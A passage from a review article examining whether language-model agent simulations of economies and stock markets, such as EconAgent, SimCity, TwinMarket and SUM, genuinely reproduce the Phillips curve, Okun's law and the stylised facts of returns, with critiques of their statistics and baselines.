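where $l_j$ is 1 if household $j$ works and 0 if it does not, and $A$ is productivity, set to 1. Output goes into a stock of goods, $G$, along with anything left over from earlier months. If household $j$ has wealth $s_j$ and wants to spend the share $p^c_j$ of it, total demand at price $P$ is

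$$D = \sum_j \frac{p^c_j s_j}{P}$$

The imbalance between the two drives both wages and prices:

$$\bar\varphi = \frac{D-G}{\max(D,G)}$$

Each household's wage changes by a random proportion between 0 and $0.05\,\bar\varphi$, and the price changes by a random proportion between 0 and $0.10\,\bar\varphi$. Suppose households want 900 units and the stock is 1,000. The imbalance $\bar\varphi$ is −100/1,000, or −0.1, so each wage falls by up to 0.5% and the price by up to 1%. About 100 units stay in stock for next month. Because each household gets its own draw, the average wage falls by close to 0.25%, while the price, with only one draw, could fall by anywhere from 0 to 1%. If the same imbalance lasted all year, wages would fall by about 3% and prices by about 6%.

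The government taxes incomes according to the 2018 US federal schedule and shares the revenue equally among all households. Once a year the bank sets the interest rate with a Taylor rule,

$$r = \max\big(r^n + \pi^t + 0.5(\pi - \pi^t) + 0.5(u^n - u),\ 0\big)$$

where $\pi$ is price inflation and $u$ is unemployment. The natural interest rate $r^n$ is 1%, the inflation target $\pi^t$ is 2% and the natural unemployment rate $u^n$ is 4%. An economy exactly on target therefore has a rate of 3%. If unemployment reached 12% while prices fell by 5%, the formula would give −4.5%, and the bank would charge nothing.

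### Results and baselines

After the third year, annual inflation stayed between −5% and 5%. Unemployment mostly stayed between 2% and 12%, so the average answer to the work question was usually between 0.88 and 0.98. The most impressive thing about the simulation is probably that Li and colleagues did not tune the households to get these numbers. Inflation was similar in a run with 300 households and in five repeated runs with 100.

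Annual unemployment and wage inflation had a correlation of −0.619. The growth rates of unemployment and real output, the variables in Li and colleagues' version of Okun's law, had a correlation of −0.918.

For comparison, Li and colleagues put other households into the same economy. Two sets followed spending rules from older agent-based models, LEN by Matthias Lengnick and CATS by Domenico Delli Gatti and co-authors. Under LEN, the share of its wealth a household spends falls slowly as its wealth grows, and under CATS, a household aims for a fixed ratio of savings to income. A third set mixed the two rules. With these rule-based households, inflation swung much more widely, sometimes beyond 20%, and unemployment and wage inflation rose together. A fourth set came from the AI Economist, which uses reinforcement learning to maximise a measure of satisfaction that rises with savings and consumption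 and falls with work. Unemployment with this set was about 46%, and Li and colleagues left it off the charts.

These baselines are weaker than they look. LEN and CATS have firms, and their rules for work make no sense without them, so Li and colleagues wrote a new rule in which a household works more when its wage is high relative to its savings. They then searched a grid of parameter values and kept the most reasonable-looking results. The two spending rules failed in an economy they were not designed for, but written rules can produce a Phillips curve. Peters and colleagues got one, along with Okun's law, from a rule-based economy with firms and banks in which households simply spend their wages.

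Li and colleagues give no margin of error for the correlation of −0.619. Their 20-year simulation gives about 20 annual points, and applying Fisher's transformation to the published figure gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.83 to −0.24. This interval is too narrow because it treats the years as independent, while unemployment in EconAgent moves in long swings. When Li and colleagues extended a run to 25 years, unemployment came back down only after year 20. The negative sign is therefore fairly secure for this run, but there is barely enough data to distinguish a loose relation from a very tight one. On this evidence, a later simulation with a correlation of −0.5 or −0.75 is neither better nor worse.

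The correlation also does not measure the slope, which economists argue over. In EconAgent, the limit of 0.05 in the wage formula largely determines the slope. Halving that limit would make wages react about half as much to the same imbalance, but would hardly change the correlation.

### Why the curve slopes down

In the usual explanation of the Phillips curve, employers compete for scarce workers when unemployment is low, and wages rise. EconAgent has no employers, and its wages respond only to the stock of goods. No household is laid off or fails to find a job. "Unemployment" is the share of household-months in which a household did not work, as determined by its own answer and a random draw.

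Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, rebuilt EconAgent's market and concluded that its Phillips curve does reflect the agents' behaviour, because no formula links employment directly to wages. A small example supports this and suggests that the formulas push against the curve. Suppose 100 households each make 10 units a month and buy 10, with nothing left over. If ten households stop working and halve their purchases, the stock falls to 900 units but demand falls only to 950, and the shortage raises wages by up to 0.26%. An idle household removes all of its output but only part of its spending, so higher unemployment tends to raise wages, as it did with the rule-based households. For wages to fall, the 90 households still at work would also have to cut their purchases by about 6%.

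Li and colleagues think that this is roughly what happened. They found that households, on average, wanted to spend a significantly smaller share of their wealth in the year with the highest unemployment than in the year with the lowest. They then gave one household's conversations from the high-unemployment year back to GPT-3.5 and asked it to explain the household's spending. The answer was that falling wages had reduced the household's expected income, so it had slightly lowered both its planned spending and its willingness to work.

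That answer differs from Li and colleagues' account in one respect, which is that falling wages lead to unemployment instead of the other way round. A model's explanation of its own decisions is weak evidence about their causes, but two other findings are consistent with this one. In Li and colleagues' regressions, a higher expected wage went with more willingness to work for over 60% of the households for whom the effect was significant. Itkin, using another language model's answers to similar prompts, also traced the curve mainly to the work decision. If this is right, EconAgent's Phillips curve is closer to a labour-supply curve, because people work more when conditions are good and stay at home when they are bad.

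Rule-based models can produce the same curve through a very different mechanism. In *United We Stand*, Caputo Bugallo, Kejsefman and Castro (2026) simulate workers who judge their bargaining power from employment in their neighbourhood. A union averages these judgements and sets the wage. The curve slopes down only when the workers organise, and it becomes steeper as they observe a wider area. A chart of unemployment against wage inflation could look much the same in this model and in EconAgent, even though EconAgent has no union or employer.

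Okun's law needs no behavioural explanation at all. Real output in EconAgent is proportional to the number of household-months worked, so output growth is

$$g_t = -\frac{u_t - u_{t-1}}{1-u_{t-1}}$$

In EconAgent, starting from 5% unemployment, an extra 1% of output always goes with a 0.95-point fall in unemployment. US estimates are about half that size, because real firms keep some of their staff through a downturn and some people who lose their jobs stop looking for work. EconAgent's design therefore guarantees a relationship with the right sign but the wrong size. Itkin found that Okun's law appears even when households toss a coin each month to decide whether to work.

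### The disagreement over EconAgent

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) write in a footnote to *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* that EconAgent, the simulation by Li and colleagues, captured Okun's law but not the Phillips curve. They do not explain why. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, use the comparison table in their SimCity paper to mark EconAgent as passing both tests.

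One possible explanation is that the two sides mean different curves. Li and colleagues plot unemployment against wage inflation, not price inflation, and the choice can matter a great deal. In one run of the rule-based economy in *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025), the wage curve had a slope of −0.27, while the price curve had a slope of −0.03 and almost no explanatory power.

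In EconAgent, however, the choice between wage and price inflation should matter little. The same imbalance moves wages and prices in the same direction, and prices move about twice as far on average. A Phillips curve using price inflation should therefore slope the same way and be about twice as steep, with somewhat more noise from the single monthly draw. Changing the measure of inflation cannot by itself turn a correlation of −0.619 into a failure to reproduce the curve.

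The likelier explanation is a mix-up, because "Okun's law but not the Phillips curve" describes how the rule-based households performed in Li and colleagues' experiment, and Feng and colleagues classify both LEN and CATS the same way. Later reruns also support Li and colleagues' result. Itkin found a negative relation using a different language model, though its strength varied with the model and the prompt, and *Shachi* (2025) reports both regularities with several underlying models.

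So by its own definition, EconAgent has a Phillips curve. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues would be right under a stricter definition, in which people who cannot find work hold down the wages of those who have it. EconAgent cannot have this kind of curve, because everyone who wants to work does, apart from the random draw. A policymaker would need the stricter kind to know how a rise in interest rates would affect jobs.

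### SimCity: firms that hire and set wages

SimCity, the simulation by Feng and colleagues, has much of what EconAgent lacks. Its firms are also language-model agents, which set output and prices, post vacancies, change wages, lay people off, borrow and buy equipment. Its 44 kinds of goods are modelled on the industries in the OECD's input-output tables, so a firm may need other firms' products to make its own. A run lasts 180 months. Households move in during the first 36, and Feng and colleagues test the economic regularities on the remaining 144, when the population is fixed.

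A household in SimCity can be unemployed because a firm dismissed it or because no vacancy matched its skills, which is much closer to real unemployment. Feng and colleagues again found a Phillips curve and Okun's law, this time using one data point per quarter. The results held in three runs with different random seeds and in a run with GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o mini.

The way Feng and colleagues measure wage inflation could by itself produce part of the Phillips curve. They divide the total of all households' salaries in one period by the total in the period before, and households without a job presumably count as zero. If so, a rise in unemployment from 5% to 6% lowers measured wage inflation by about one percentage point, even if no firm changes any wage. Their other measure, the change in the GDP deflator, does not have this problem. Neither does EconAgent's wage measure, because it includes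 a wage for every household, whether or not the household is working.

SimCity also reproduces four regularities that EconAgent could not have shown, because it had neither firms nor different goods. The first is the Beveridge curve, the tendency for vacancies to be scarce when unemployment is high. CATS, whose agents follow written rules, also reproduces it. The other three are Engel's law, investment that is more volatile than consumption, and the expected price elasticities, with food purchases responding little to price and vehicle purchases responding strongly.

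Feng and colleagues interpret Engel's law as a sign that the agents have human-like preferences, but SimCity's rules could also produce it. Every household must spend a minimum amount on certain essential goods. If food is among them, as seems likely, a minimum of 300 takes up 30% of an income of 1,000 and 10% of an income of 3,000, whatever the language model decides. The same requirement would make demand for food insensitive to price. Investment may be volatile for a similar reason. Household investments collect in a common pool until there is enough money to found a new firm, so this part of investment comes in lumps. These constraints don't make the results wrong, but without a run that makes random choices within them, readers can't tell how much the language model contributed.

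The simulation is less realistic in other respects. In the example prompt that Feng and colleagues print, an unemployed household with about 1,900 in cash can borrow more than 240,000. They state that they have not calibrated the simulation against real data and that it predicts nothing about the real world.

SimCity's shock experiments better show the value of simulating a richer economy. In one, Feng and colleagues halved the prices of seven goods at the start of year 15 and ran the simulation for six more years, during which prices gradually returned to their old levels. In another, they changed firms' skill requirements so that information technology replaced physical labour, and a lasting income gap opened between households with the two kinds of skill. An economics student would predict both outcomes, though, and Feng and colleagues do not compare the size or speed of either response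 with a historical case.

### EconAI: memory and mood

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *EconAI*, keep EconAgent's basic design and its imbalance formula for wages and prices. They add capital to production, a long-term memory that stores summaries of past events, and a number for each household's mood, the economic sentiment index:

$$ESI_t = \lambda\,ESI_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,ESI_{t,LLM}$$

The last term is the model's latest assessment of the economy, and $\lambda$ lies between 0.8 and 0.95. At 0.9, one quarter's pessimistic assessment moves the index only a tenth of the way towards it. When a household is not confident in its decision, the program uses the index to adjust it, so a negative index lowers spending and raises willingness to work.

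The Phillips correlation over 20 simulated years was −0.522. The 95% interval, calculated as before from the 20 annual points, runs from about −0.78 to −0.10, so this result is indistinguishable from EconAgent's. Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01, but a correlation of this size over 20 points gives that only in a one-sided test. They also write that EconAgent and the other baselines each fail the Phillips test, the Okun test or both. They do not specify which test EconAgent fails, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' figures.

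Liu and colleagues attribute the downward slope to households that spend less when they fear unemployment. But the mood adjustment itself should work against a Phillips curve. Gloomy households spend less, which lowers wages, and work more, which lowers unemployment. Falling wages would then coincide with low unemployment, the opposite of a Phillips curve. The downward slope must therefore have another source, probably GPT-4o mini's unadjusted answers.

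Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time over a ten-year span. Unemployment fluctuated sharply without the historical memory and was also more volatile without the sentiment index. Removing investment reduced the fluctuations, which implies that investment destabilises the economy, although they conclude the opposite. They report no repeated runs for these comparisons, so it is unclear how much of any difference is due to chance.

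### Other economies, and one in which prices hardly move

Newer systems have added parts faster than they have added tests. In *AgentEconomist*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an economy with households, firms, a government and a bank, in which wages and employment emerge from a labour market. They use it as the laboratory for a research assistant and evaluate the quality of the assistant's hypotheses. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), language-model households discuss the economy they live in, but a rule-based firm still updates that economy after they decide.

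Chen and Chen (2026), in *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware LLM-Driven Generative System*, give 100 agents a memory that fades over time and score the results against real data. Their system scores 81.5% for realistic volatility in series such as GDP, against 75.8% for simpler language-model agents and 60.5% for the better of two rule-based models. It also identifies 70.9% of yearly turning points between booms and recessions. These scores are hard to interpret because agents that act at random get only 0.5% on yearly turning points, and a random series should match more than that by chance. Chen and Chen do not test the Phillips curve.

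Han, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* and concluded that simulated economies with validated economic mechanisms are still rare.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) studies the step that EconAgent and EconAI leave to a formula. It places 100 agents in a model of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 priced menu items. Some agents own businesses and can set prices and pay wages. The program records every rupee, so Regmi and colleagues could trace the money. The agents ran on a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

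They varied tourist arrivals from 0.5 to 6 per simulated hour, with nine runs at each level. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high at the highest arrival rate as at the lowest. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about three times as much. Wages were only 1.03 times as high, which is indistinguishable from no change, and their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Only about 0.3% of menu items ever changed price. The agents used the price-setting action about 18 times per run, out of about 28,000 actions.

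A Phillips curve requires wages or prices to respond to changes in demand. In EconAgent, a formula adjusts them every month. Regmi and colleagues left the response to the agents, and wages and prices barely responded, so their simulated economy had no Phillips curve. Money given directly to households barely circulated either. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each and still held 96.7% of the extra money at the end of the run.

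The runs lasted only two simulated weeks, however. Few real cafés reprint their menus or renegotiate wages within two weeks of a busy spell, so the agents may have been no slower to adjust than people. Regmi and colleagues also point out that the starting menu makes prices sticky by design. They ran the town for up to 26 weeks, but without varying the number of tourists. Over that longer period, the distribution of wealth shifted considerably, although it had looked almost fixed after two weeks. Wages and prices might also shift if the tourists kept coming for a year. Such an experiment would test more directly whether language-model agents can produce a Phillips curve without a formula that adjusts wages for them.

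## Simulated stock markets and the statistics of returns

EconAgent's wages and prices came from a formula. Simulated stock markets similarly use a program to turn traders' orders into a share price, and that program can make returns more or less volatile before anyone compares them with real data.

### How orders become a price

The simplest program is a price-impact rule, which moves the price in proportion to the gap between buyers and sellers:

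$$r_t = \lambda\,\frac{B_t - S_t}{N}$$

Here $r_t$ is the return, $B_t$ and $S_t$ are the numbers of buyers and sellers, $N$ is the number of traders, and the coupling $\lambda$ sets how much an imbalance between buyers and sellers moves the price. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and 100 traders, 60 buyers and 40 sellers raise the price by 1%.

If traders ignore the price, a larger $\lambda$ stretches every return by the same factor and leaves the kurtosis unchanged. If they follow trends or each other, a larger $\lambda$ can change the shape of the distribution. A small rise attracts buyers, their orders push the price up further, and occasionally nearly everyone ends up on the same side. Itkin fitted a simple rule to language models' trading decisions and got an excess kurtosis near 0 with moderate coupling and above 7 with strong coupling, so the choice of $\lambda$ partly determines how fat the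 tails are.

Most of the better-known systems match orders as an exchange does. A call auction collects all the orders and sets the single price at which the most shares trade. Suppose buyers want 300 shares at up to 10.10 and another 300 at up to 10.00, while sellers offer 200 shares at 9.90 or more and another 200 at 10.00 or more. At 10.10 buyers take only 300 shares, and at 9.90 sellers offer only 200. At 10.00 all 400 shares on offer sell, so the price is 10.00.

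In a continuous double auction, each new order trades at once against the best waiting order on the other side, and any remainder waits in the order book. When few orders are waiting, an ordinary purchase can move the price a long way, so large returns do not require unusual behaviour. Wheeler and Varner (2023) built such a market without language models, and it showed several stylised facts even though they had not fitted it to historical prices.

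### TwinMarket's investors

*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 investors, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, who traded from 15 June to 15 November 2023. They could buy and sell ten sector indexes built from the 50 largest and most liquid shares in Shanghai. The financial index contains eleven companies, but the property and tourism indexes contain one each.

The investors' profiles are based on 639 real users of Xueqiu, a Chinese social network for investors, and their 11,965 recorded trades. From these trades, Yang and colleagues measured how often each user traded, how few different shares they held, how much they liked lottery-like shares, and how strongly they tended to sell winners and keep losers (the disposition effect). They drew simulated investors from the joint distribution of these measures and the users' gender, location and number of followers, then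 described each investor in words. One profile describes a man from Hubei who quickly sells anything that has gained more than 10% and often buys more of whatever is losing.

GPT-4o then scored how rational each profile was. The top 40% became fundamentalists, and the rest became technical traders, who follow price trends. Each investor in the top 10% received ten times as much money as each of the others, so these ten investors started with about 53% of the total. Yang and colleagues based these proportions on surveys of Chinese investors.

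The prompts follow the belief-desire-intention framework, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s for designing software agents. An investor's belief is a paragraph about the economy, share valuations, the recent trend, other investors' mood and the investor's own skill. Its desire is the information it wants to look up, and its intention is the action it takes, such as placing an order or writing a forum post.

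On a trading day, an investor reads the forum and can like or repost posts. It then searches a database of real news and company announcements from 2023, rewrites its belief, chooses some indexes and asks for price data up to the day before. Finally, it decides what share of its wealth to trade and at what price, and writes a post. The forum mostly shows investors posts by others who trade similar indexes. A popular post loses about two thirds of its ranking score within its first day, so opinions spread quickly and then fade.

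A call auction modelled on the Chinese exchanges matches the orders, and prices can move by at most 10% a day in either direction. Yang and colleagues also end a run early if a price exceeds preset volatility limits or if too many investors stop trading. Both rules affect the tails of the return distribution, because the price limit caps the largest returns and the stopping rule cuts short the most volatile runs.

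### The reported facts and the bubble

Yang and colleagues report four stylised facts, mostly as charts. Returns have a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve, and GARCH persistence is close to 1. The other two are less standard. Trading volume is positively correlated with returns, whereas Cont's list relates volume to the size of returns, whether up or down. They also report a leverage effect, which links falls to later volatility, but their evidence is a weak autocorrelation of negative returns, which they interpret as persistence in downturns.

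The cause of the volatility clustering is also unclear. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) treats traders' switching between styles as crucial, as many older models do, and reports that language-model agents switch in ways that only partly fit theories of human investors. TwinMarket's investors cannot switch, because the system prompt fixes each one's type. If volatility in TwinMarket does cluster, the cause must be something else, such as the timing of the news, shared swings in mood or the orders of the ten rich investors.

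Yang and colleagues also describe a bubble. Each day GPT-4o scores the five parts of every investor's belief, and the average score rises and falls with the price. In their account, optimistic investors buy and push the price up, the rise confirms their optimism, and the price moves further from fundamental value until it collapses.

The chart of belief and price would look similar if prices mostly drove beliefs. Every belief must include a view of the recent trend, so beliefs follow prices whether or not they also drive them. Yang and colleagues' planted rumours lowered both beliefs and prices, which is better evidence that beliefs can move the market. The chart also has no estimate of fundamental value, so a reader cannot distinguish a bubble from a market that rose on good news and fell on bad news.

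### What 100 trading days can establish

Five months contain about 100 trading days, which is very little data for statistics that depend on rare events, and a single day can determine whether a simulated market has fat tails. If 99 days of returns follow a bell curve and one more day has a move of five standard deviations, excess kurtosis rises from 0 to about 3, the bottom of the usual range for daily data.

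The tail exponent $\alpha$ is even harder to estimate, because only the largest returns are informative. The largest 5% of 100 returns are five numbers, and the standard estimate from them has an error of about 45%. A true exponent of 3 could easily be estimated as 2 or 4, the two ends of the range for real markets.

The benchmarks for kurtosis are not much steadier. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers another simulated Chinese market, lists kurtosis values (without subtracting 3) of about 7, 16 and 151 for three real Chinese indices. A sample of 100 returns could not reach the highest of these, because its kurtosis cannot exceed about 98, even if 99 of the returns are zero.

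GARCH persistence, written $\alpha + \beta$ with a different $\alpha$, determines how long a burst of volatility takes to fade by half:

$$\text{half-life} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(\alpha+\beta)}$$

At 0.95 the half-life is about 14 days. At 0.99 it is 69 days, so 100 days is only enough time for one or two bursts.

A persistence close to 1 can also be misleading. A calm stretch followed by a turbulent one, such as a bubble that bursts, pushes the estimate towards 1 even if volatility does not cluster within either stretch. And when $\alpha$ is near zero, so that yesterday's move hardly affects today's volatility, the data barely constrain $\beta$, and $\alpha + \beta$ can come out close to 1 in a market without any clustering. Yang and colleagues report only that the sum is close to 1, but they would need a clearly positive $\alpha$ to rule out this second possibility.

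Pooling the ten indexes gives about 1,000 returns, but they contain much less information than 1,000 independent returns because the same investors trade all ten indexes and read the same news. Mixing calm and volatile indexes would also fatten the tails of the pooled returns even if no single index had fat tails. Simulating the same five months many times would help more than pooling.

On this evidence, TwinMarket's returns are compatible with the stylised facts, but 100 days of data are too few to distinguish a market that has these properties from many that lack them.

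### Different models and different instructions

*When AI Meets Finance (StockAgent)* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a market with two shares, based on real companies but called A and B so that the model cannot use what it remembers about them. The 200 traders start with between 100,000 and 5 million in cash and shares, and each has one of four personalities, such as conservative or aggressive. They can borrow, and at the end of each day they post tips on a message board. Their orders go into an order book, but the official price changes only at the end of each of the three daily sessions, to the price of the last trade. One small trade at an unusual price can therefore set the price that everyone sees next.

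Zhang and colleagues ran the market for ten days with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and again with Google's Gemini Pro. They had valued share A at 26 to 27 at the start by discounting the company's expected cash flows. The GPT traders priced it at 55.70, about twice that value, and the Gemini traders at 23.46. For share B, valued at 40 to 44, the GPT traders' price was 43.43 and the Gemini traders' was 36.03. The GPT traders exchanged 3.1 million shares of A in 384 trades, while the Gemini traders exchanged 129,000 in 800 trades.

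This finding is useful for studying AI traders, because a market's prices could depend heavily on which company's model most of them use. It is a defect when the simulation is meant to represent people, and nothing in the simulation indicates which model behaves more like them.

The trading volume in StockAgent also partly reflects the wording of its prompts, one of which includes the instruction "Encourage buying and selling as much as you can". Zhang and colleagues judged the simulation by price trends, trading activity and profits, and did not test for the facts on Cont's list. *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents*, also from 2024, instead checked whether a simulated market responds sensibly to events such as an interest-rate cut, an inflation shock or the arrival of a very large trader.

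Lopez-Lira (2025) built an open platform on which language models trade several shares, borrow money, bet on falling prices and face forced sales when their losses grow too large. Lopez-Lira reported in a presentation of the results that the market's behaviour resembled that of real markets. The traders also followed their instructions very closely, even when this lost them money, and did not try to make money unless their prompts told them to.

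This helps a researcher who wants to control the traders, but it weakens the evidence that a match provides. If a prompt tells some traders to buy whatever is cheap, prices will tend to return to fundamental value because the researcher wrote value investors into the market. Hirano found that the prompts also determined whether the stylised facts appeared in the return statistics.

### Fifteen thousand participants, mostly without a language model

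*MarketSim* (2026) is much larger, with over 15,000 participants and a continuous double auction modelled on NASDAQ that processes orders at nanosecond resolution. A language model would be far too slow for this, so the simulation divides the work between managers and traders, as an investment firm does. A manager agent running on a language model reads news, company reports and market data, then estimates a reasonable price and sets weights for different trading strategies. Each of the firm's trader agents draws a strategy at random according to these weights and trades by formula. If the manager gives value trading a weight of 0.7, about seven in ten of its traders follow the value rule.

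The other participants follow written rules. Noise traders place one random order a day, momentum traders follow moving averages, and value traders use the average of the managers' prices with some random variation. Market makers, dealers who always offer to both buy and sell, adjust their prices and quantities as volatility and volume change.

The simulation in *MarketSim* uses more than 12,000 real news articles, policy documents and earnings reports. It covers companies from eight industries and three kinds of real event: the tariff shock of April 2025, the market's reaction to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and earnings announcements. According to the paper, the simulated market reproduces all five stylised facts in its benchmark.

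Much of this market would exist without the language model, and Wheeler and Varner's order book showed several stylised facts without one. Market makers that react to volatility could also help prolong it. *MarketSim* reports that removing any of its main design features makes the results substantially worse, but measuring how much the language model contributes would require a run in which the managers choose their prices and weights at random.

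*Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), by Ryuji Hashimoto and colleagues, uses the stylised facts more cautiously. They took a market of rule-based traders and added traders that use a language model to decide whether to buy or sell, while rules still set the prices and sizes of the orders. The market kept its stylised facts, which they treat as a sign that the new traders had not disrupted the market. Their case for the language model is that the mixed market reproduced a pattern from real markets that the rule-based traders alone could not, in which shares close to their all-time high tend to earn lower returns afterwards.

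### Following the index is a different test

Many of these projects also compare the simulated price with the real one day by day, which is called tracking. A simulation can track prices well but reproduce the stylised facts badly, or the reverse.

Suppose a simulated index rises by exactly 1% whenever the real index rises and falls by exactly 1% whenever it falls. Its daily returns would have a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 with the real ones, but no extreme values or volatility clustering, because every move is the same size. Real returns from another year would have all the right statistics but a correlation of about zero with this year's returns.

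Stylised facts do not depend on dates, so they test what kind of market the simulation produces. Tracking tests whether the simulated traders react to each day's events in the same direction as the real market. An excellent simulation might still track poorly. If interactions between traders cause some crashes, as in Lux and Marchesi's model, a second copy of the real market with the same news would crash on different days. A simulation may also track well because it uses information that real traders did not have, such as a language model's memory of what happened that year.

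Yang and colleagues tested how closely a simulated index with 1,000 investors tracked the real one over the same five months. The typical error was 0.02, the correlation 0.77 and the maximum cross-correlation 0.9998. The run shows that the system works with ten times as many investors and that its index stays near the real one, but none of these measures tests for fat tails or volatility clustering.

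The last figure is much less impressive than it looks, because it was probably calculated without first subtracting each series' average. Calculated that way, two indexes that both start at 1 and typically differ by 0.02 have a cross-correlation of 0.9998. Even a flat line would have a cross-correlation of 0.9995 with an index that typically strays 3% from it.

*MarketSim*'s average error of 3.48% should also be compared with a simple baseline, the forecast that the price will not change. For a share whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, that forecast's error averages about 2.4% over five days and about 3.4% over ten. *MarketSim* outperforms other simulators, but whether it outperforms this forecast depends on the length of the test and the volatility of the shares.

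### SUM and the Chinese index

In 2026, Cao and colleagues compared several systems on the same shares. They propose a hybrid called SUM, in which a language model interprets the news and formulas place the orders. They designed it partly because agents with more cautious personas did not reliably place smaller orders in StockAgent and TwinMarket.

SUM has value, momentum and noise investors. Once a day, for each share, the language model reads the public information on behalf of each type and returns a few scores between −1 and 1. Every investor combines these with market data and some random variation of its own to get an expected return $\mu$, and the share of its wealth that it wants to trade is

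$$z = w \tanh(\mu/\gamma)$$

where $w$ is the maximum for its type (0.6 for value investors) and $\gamma$ measures its caution. With $\mu = 0.05$, a bold value investor with $\gamma = 0.04$ trades 51% of its wealth, and a cautious one with $\gamma = 0.12$ trades 24%. Because investors of the same type share the scores, adding investors requires no more calls to the language model. In a six-day test with 500 investors, StockAgent and TwinMarket used about 70 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as SUM.

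The main comparison covers 50 large Chinese shares over 117 trading days, from January to June 2025. Cao and colleagues rebuilt StockAgent and TwinMarket inside their own market, using the small model Qwen3-8B and 500 investors for each, so the results are weak evidence about the original systems. A fourth market used 1,000 investors that followed written rules instead of a language model.

| Compared with the real index | SUM | StockAgent | TwinMarket | Rule-based |
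|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of daily returns | 0.264 | 0.250 | 0.201 | −0.089 |
| Error in standard deviation (percentage points) | 0.718 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 0.902 |
| Distance between return distributions (percentage points) | 0.526 | 0.573 | 0.594 | 0.534 |

The distance in the last row is how far, on average, one would have to shift the simulated returns to match the distribution of the real ones. It is the closest of the three measures to a stylised-fact test. The rule-based investors beat StockAgent and TwinMarket on it and nearly match SUM, but they come last on correlation.

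Correlations from 117 days are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.43 for SUM and from 0.02 to 0.37 for TwinMarket, so the order of the three language-model systems could be chance. Their lead over the rule-based market is larger, but they had advantages unrelated to reading skill. Each includes a large institutional investor that sees the next trading day's news in advance, and their runs also receive weekly feedback from real prices. StockAgent and TwinMarket reuse the institution's decisions from the SUM run. News about tomorrow often explains tomorrow's prices, so this investor could account for much of the positive correlation in all three markets.

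Cao and colleagues disclose all of this, and that they chose the measures and the SUM runs after seeing the results. SUM's correlation comes from a run with 1,000 investors, but its distance figure is from a separate run with 100. A third SUM run over the same six months had a correlation of −0.130 with the real index. The two SUM correlations differ by 0.39, about six times the gap between SUM and TwinMarket.

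Cao and colleagues also ran a six-day test with five shares and equal numbers of investors, in which SUM had the smallest error for each number of investors. With 500 investors, its typical error was 22 points on an index that started at 1,000, compared with 32 for StockAgent and 35 for TwinMarket. With 1,000 investors, SUM's error rose to 33. If an index has a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, a forecast of no change would typically miss by about 28 points over six days. The team ran each setting only once.

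The SUM run with the negative correlation did better on volatility clustering. The correlation between the sizes of one day's return and the next was 0.173, against 0.151 in the real market. With 117 days, however, a correlation below about 0.18 is indistinguishable from zero, so neither the simulation nor the real market clearly showed volatility clustering in this period. Cao and colleagues' own checklist also requires a correlation above 0.2 between trading volume and the size of returns, and in this run it was 0.07.

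## Replacing the agents or the model to find what produces the match

When a simulation matches the facts, several of its parts could be responsible, including the language model, the wording of the prompts, the number of agents and the formulas that turn decisions into prices. Researchers can test this by replacing one part, keeping the others and running the simulation again, but few have done so. The most thorough attempt is by Itkin, who rebuilt EconAgent's market in code and filled it with different kinds of household.

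### Households that toss a coin

The correlation of −0.918 that Li and colleagues reported for Okun's law, apparently EconAgent's best result, reflects an accounting identity. As the earlier section on simulated economies showed, output growth in the model always equals $-(u_t-u_{t-1})/(1-u_{t-1})$. If unemployment rises from 4% to 6%, output falls by 2/96, or 2.1%, whatever the households' reasons for not working. Textbook estimates for the United States would put growth four or five points below normal for the same rise in unemployment.

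Itkin tested this with households that work with a probability of one half each month, whatever their circumstances. Their Okun correlation was −0.998.

It may seem odd that coin-tossers obey Okun's law better than GPT-3.5's households did. The probable reason is that Li and colleagues use the growth rate of unemployment, $\gamma_t$, which counts a rise from 4% to 6% as 50%. In those terms the identity becomes

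$$g_t = -\frac{u_{t-1}}{1-u_{t-1}}\,\gamma_t$$

The multiplier is about 0.04 when unemployment starts at 4% and about 0.14 when it starts at 12%. If unemployment moves between those levels, the points do not all lie on one line, and the correlation falls short of −1. With coin-tossing agents, unemployment stays within a few percentage points of 50% and the multiplier stays close to 1. The gap between −0.918 and −0.998 would then reflect how much unemployment varied, and a correlation closer to −1 would not be a better result.

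Itkin concludes from this that, before using any regularity as a test, a researcher should check whether a behaviour-free policy already produces it, and drop the test if so. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, agents of every kind would pass EconAgent's Okun test, so a pass would leave the probability at 30%.

The same doubt applies, less strongly, to EconAI. Liu and colleagues added capital to the production formula, so output can change without a change in employment. But unless capital varies a lot from year to year, most of the variation in output still comes from employment, and the formula again produces Okun's law.

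### The decision behind the Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is a better test, because no formula in EconAgent ties wages directly to employment. To find out which decisions produce it, Itkin replaced the households with surrogates, which are simple fitted rules that imitate a language model's decisions. Each surrogate has twelve parameters, six for its willingness to work and six for the share of its wealth it spends. Each rule is a weighted sum of a constant, three variables describing the household's state, the interest rate and a signal of price movements, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The weights are fitted to individual decisions without using the Phillips correlation, so the correlation can serve as a test afterwards.

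Itkin first ran a control in which the surrogates copied decisions made by a hand-written rule that has households work more when prices rise. These surrogates gave a Phillips correlation of −0.57 ± 0.14. Surrogates that copied a rule without this response gave almost no correlation.

Households that work less when prices fall produce the curve because EconAgent's formula moves prices and wages in the same direction, so they also work less when wages fall.

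Next, Itkin looked for the strongest curve that each of three kinds of behaviour could produce on its own:

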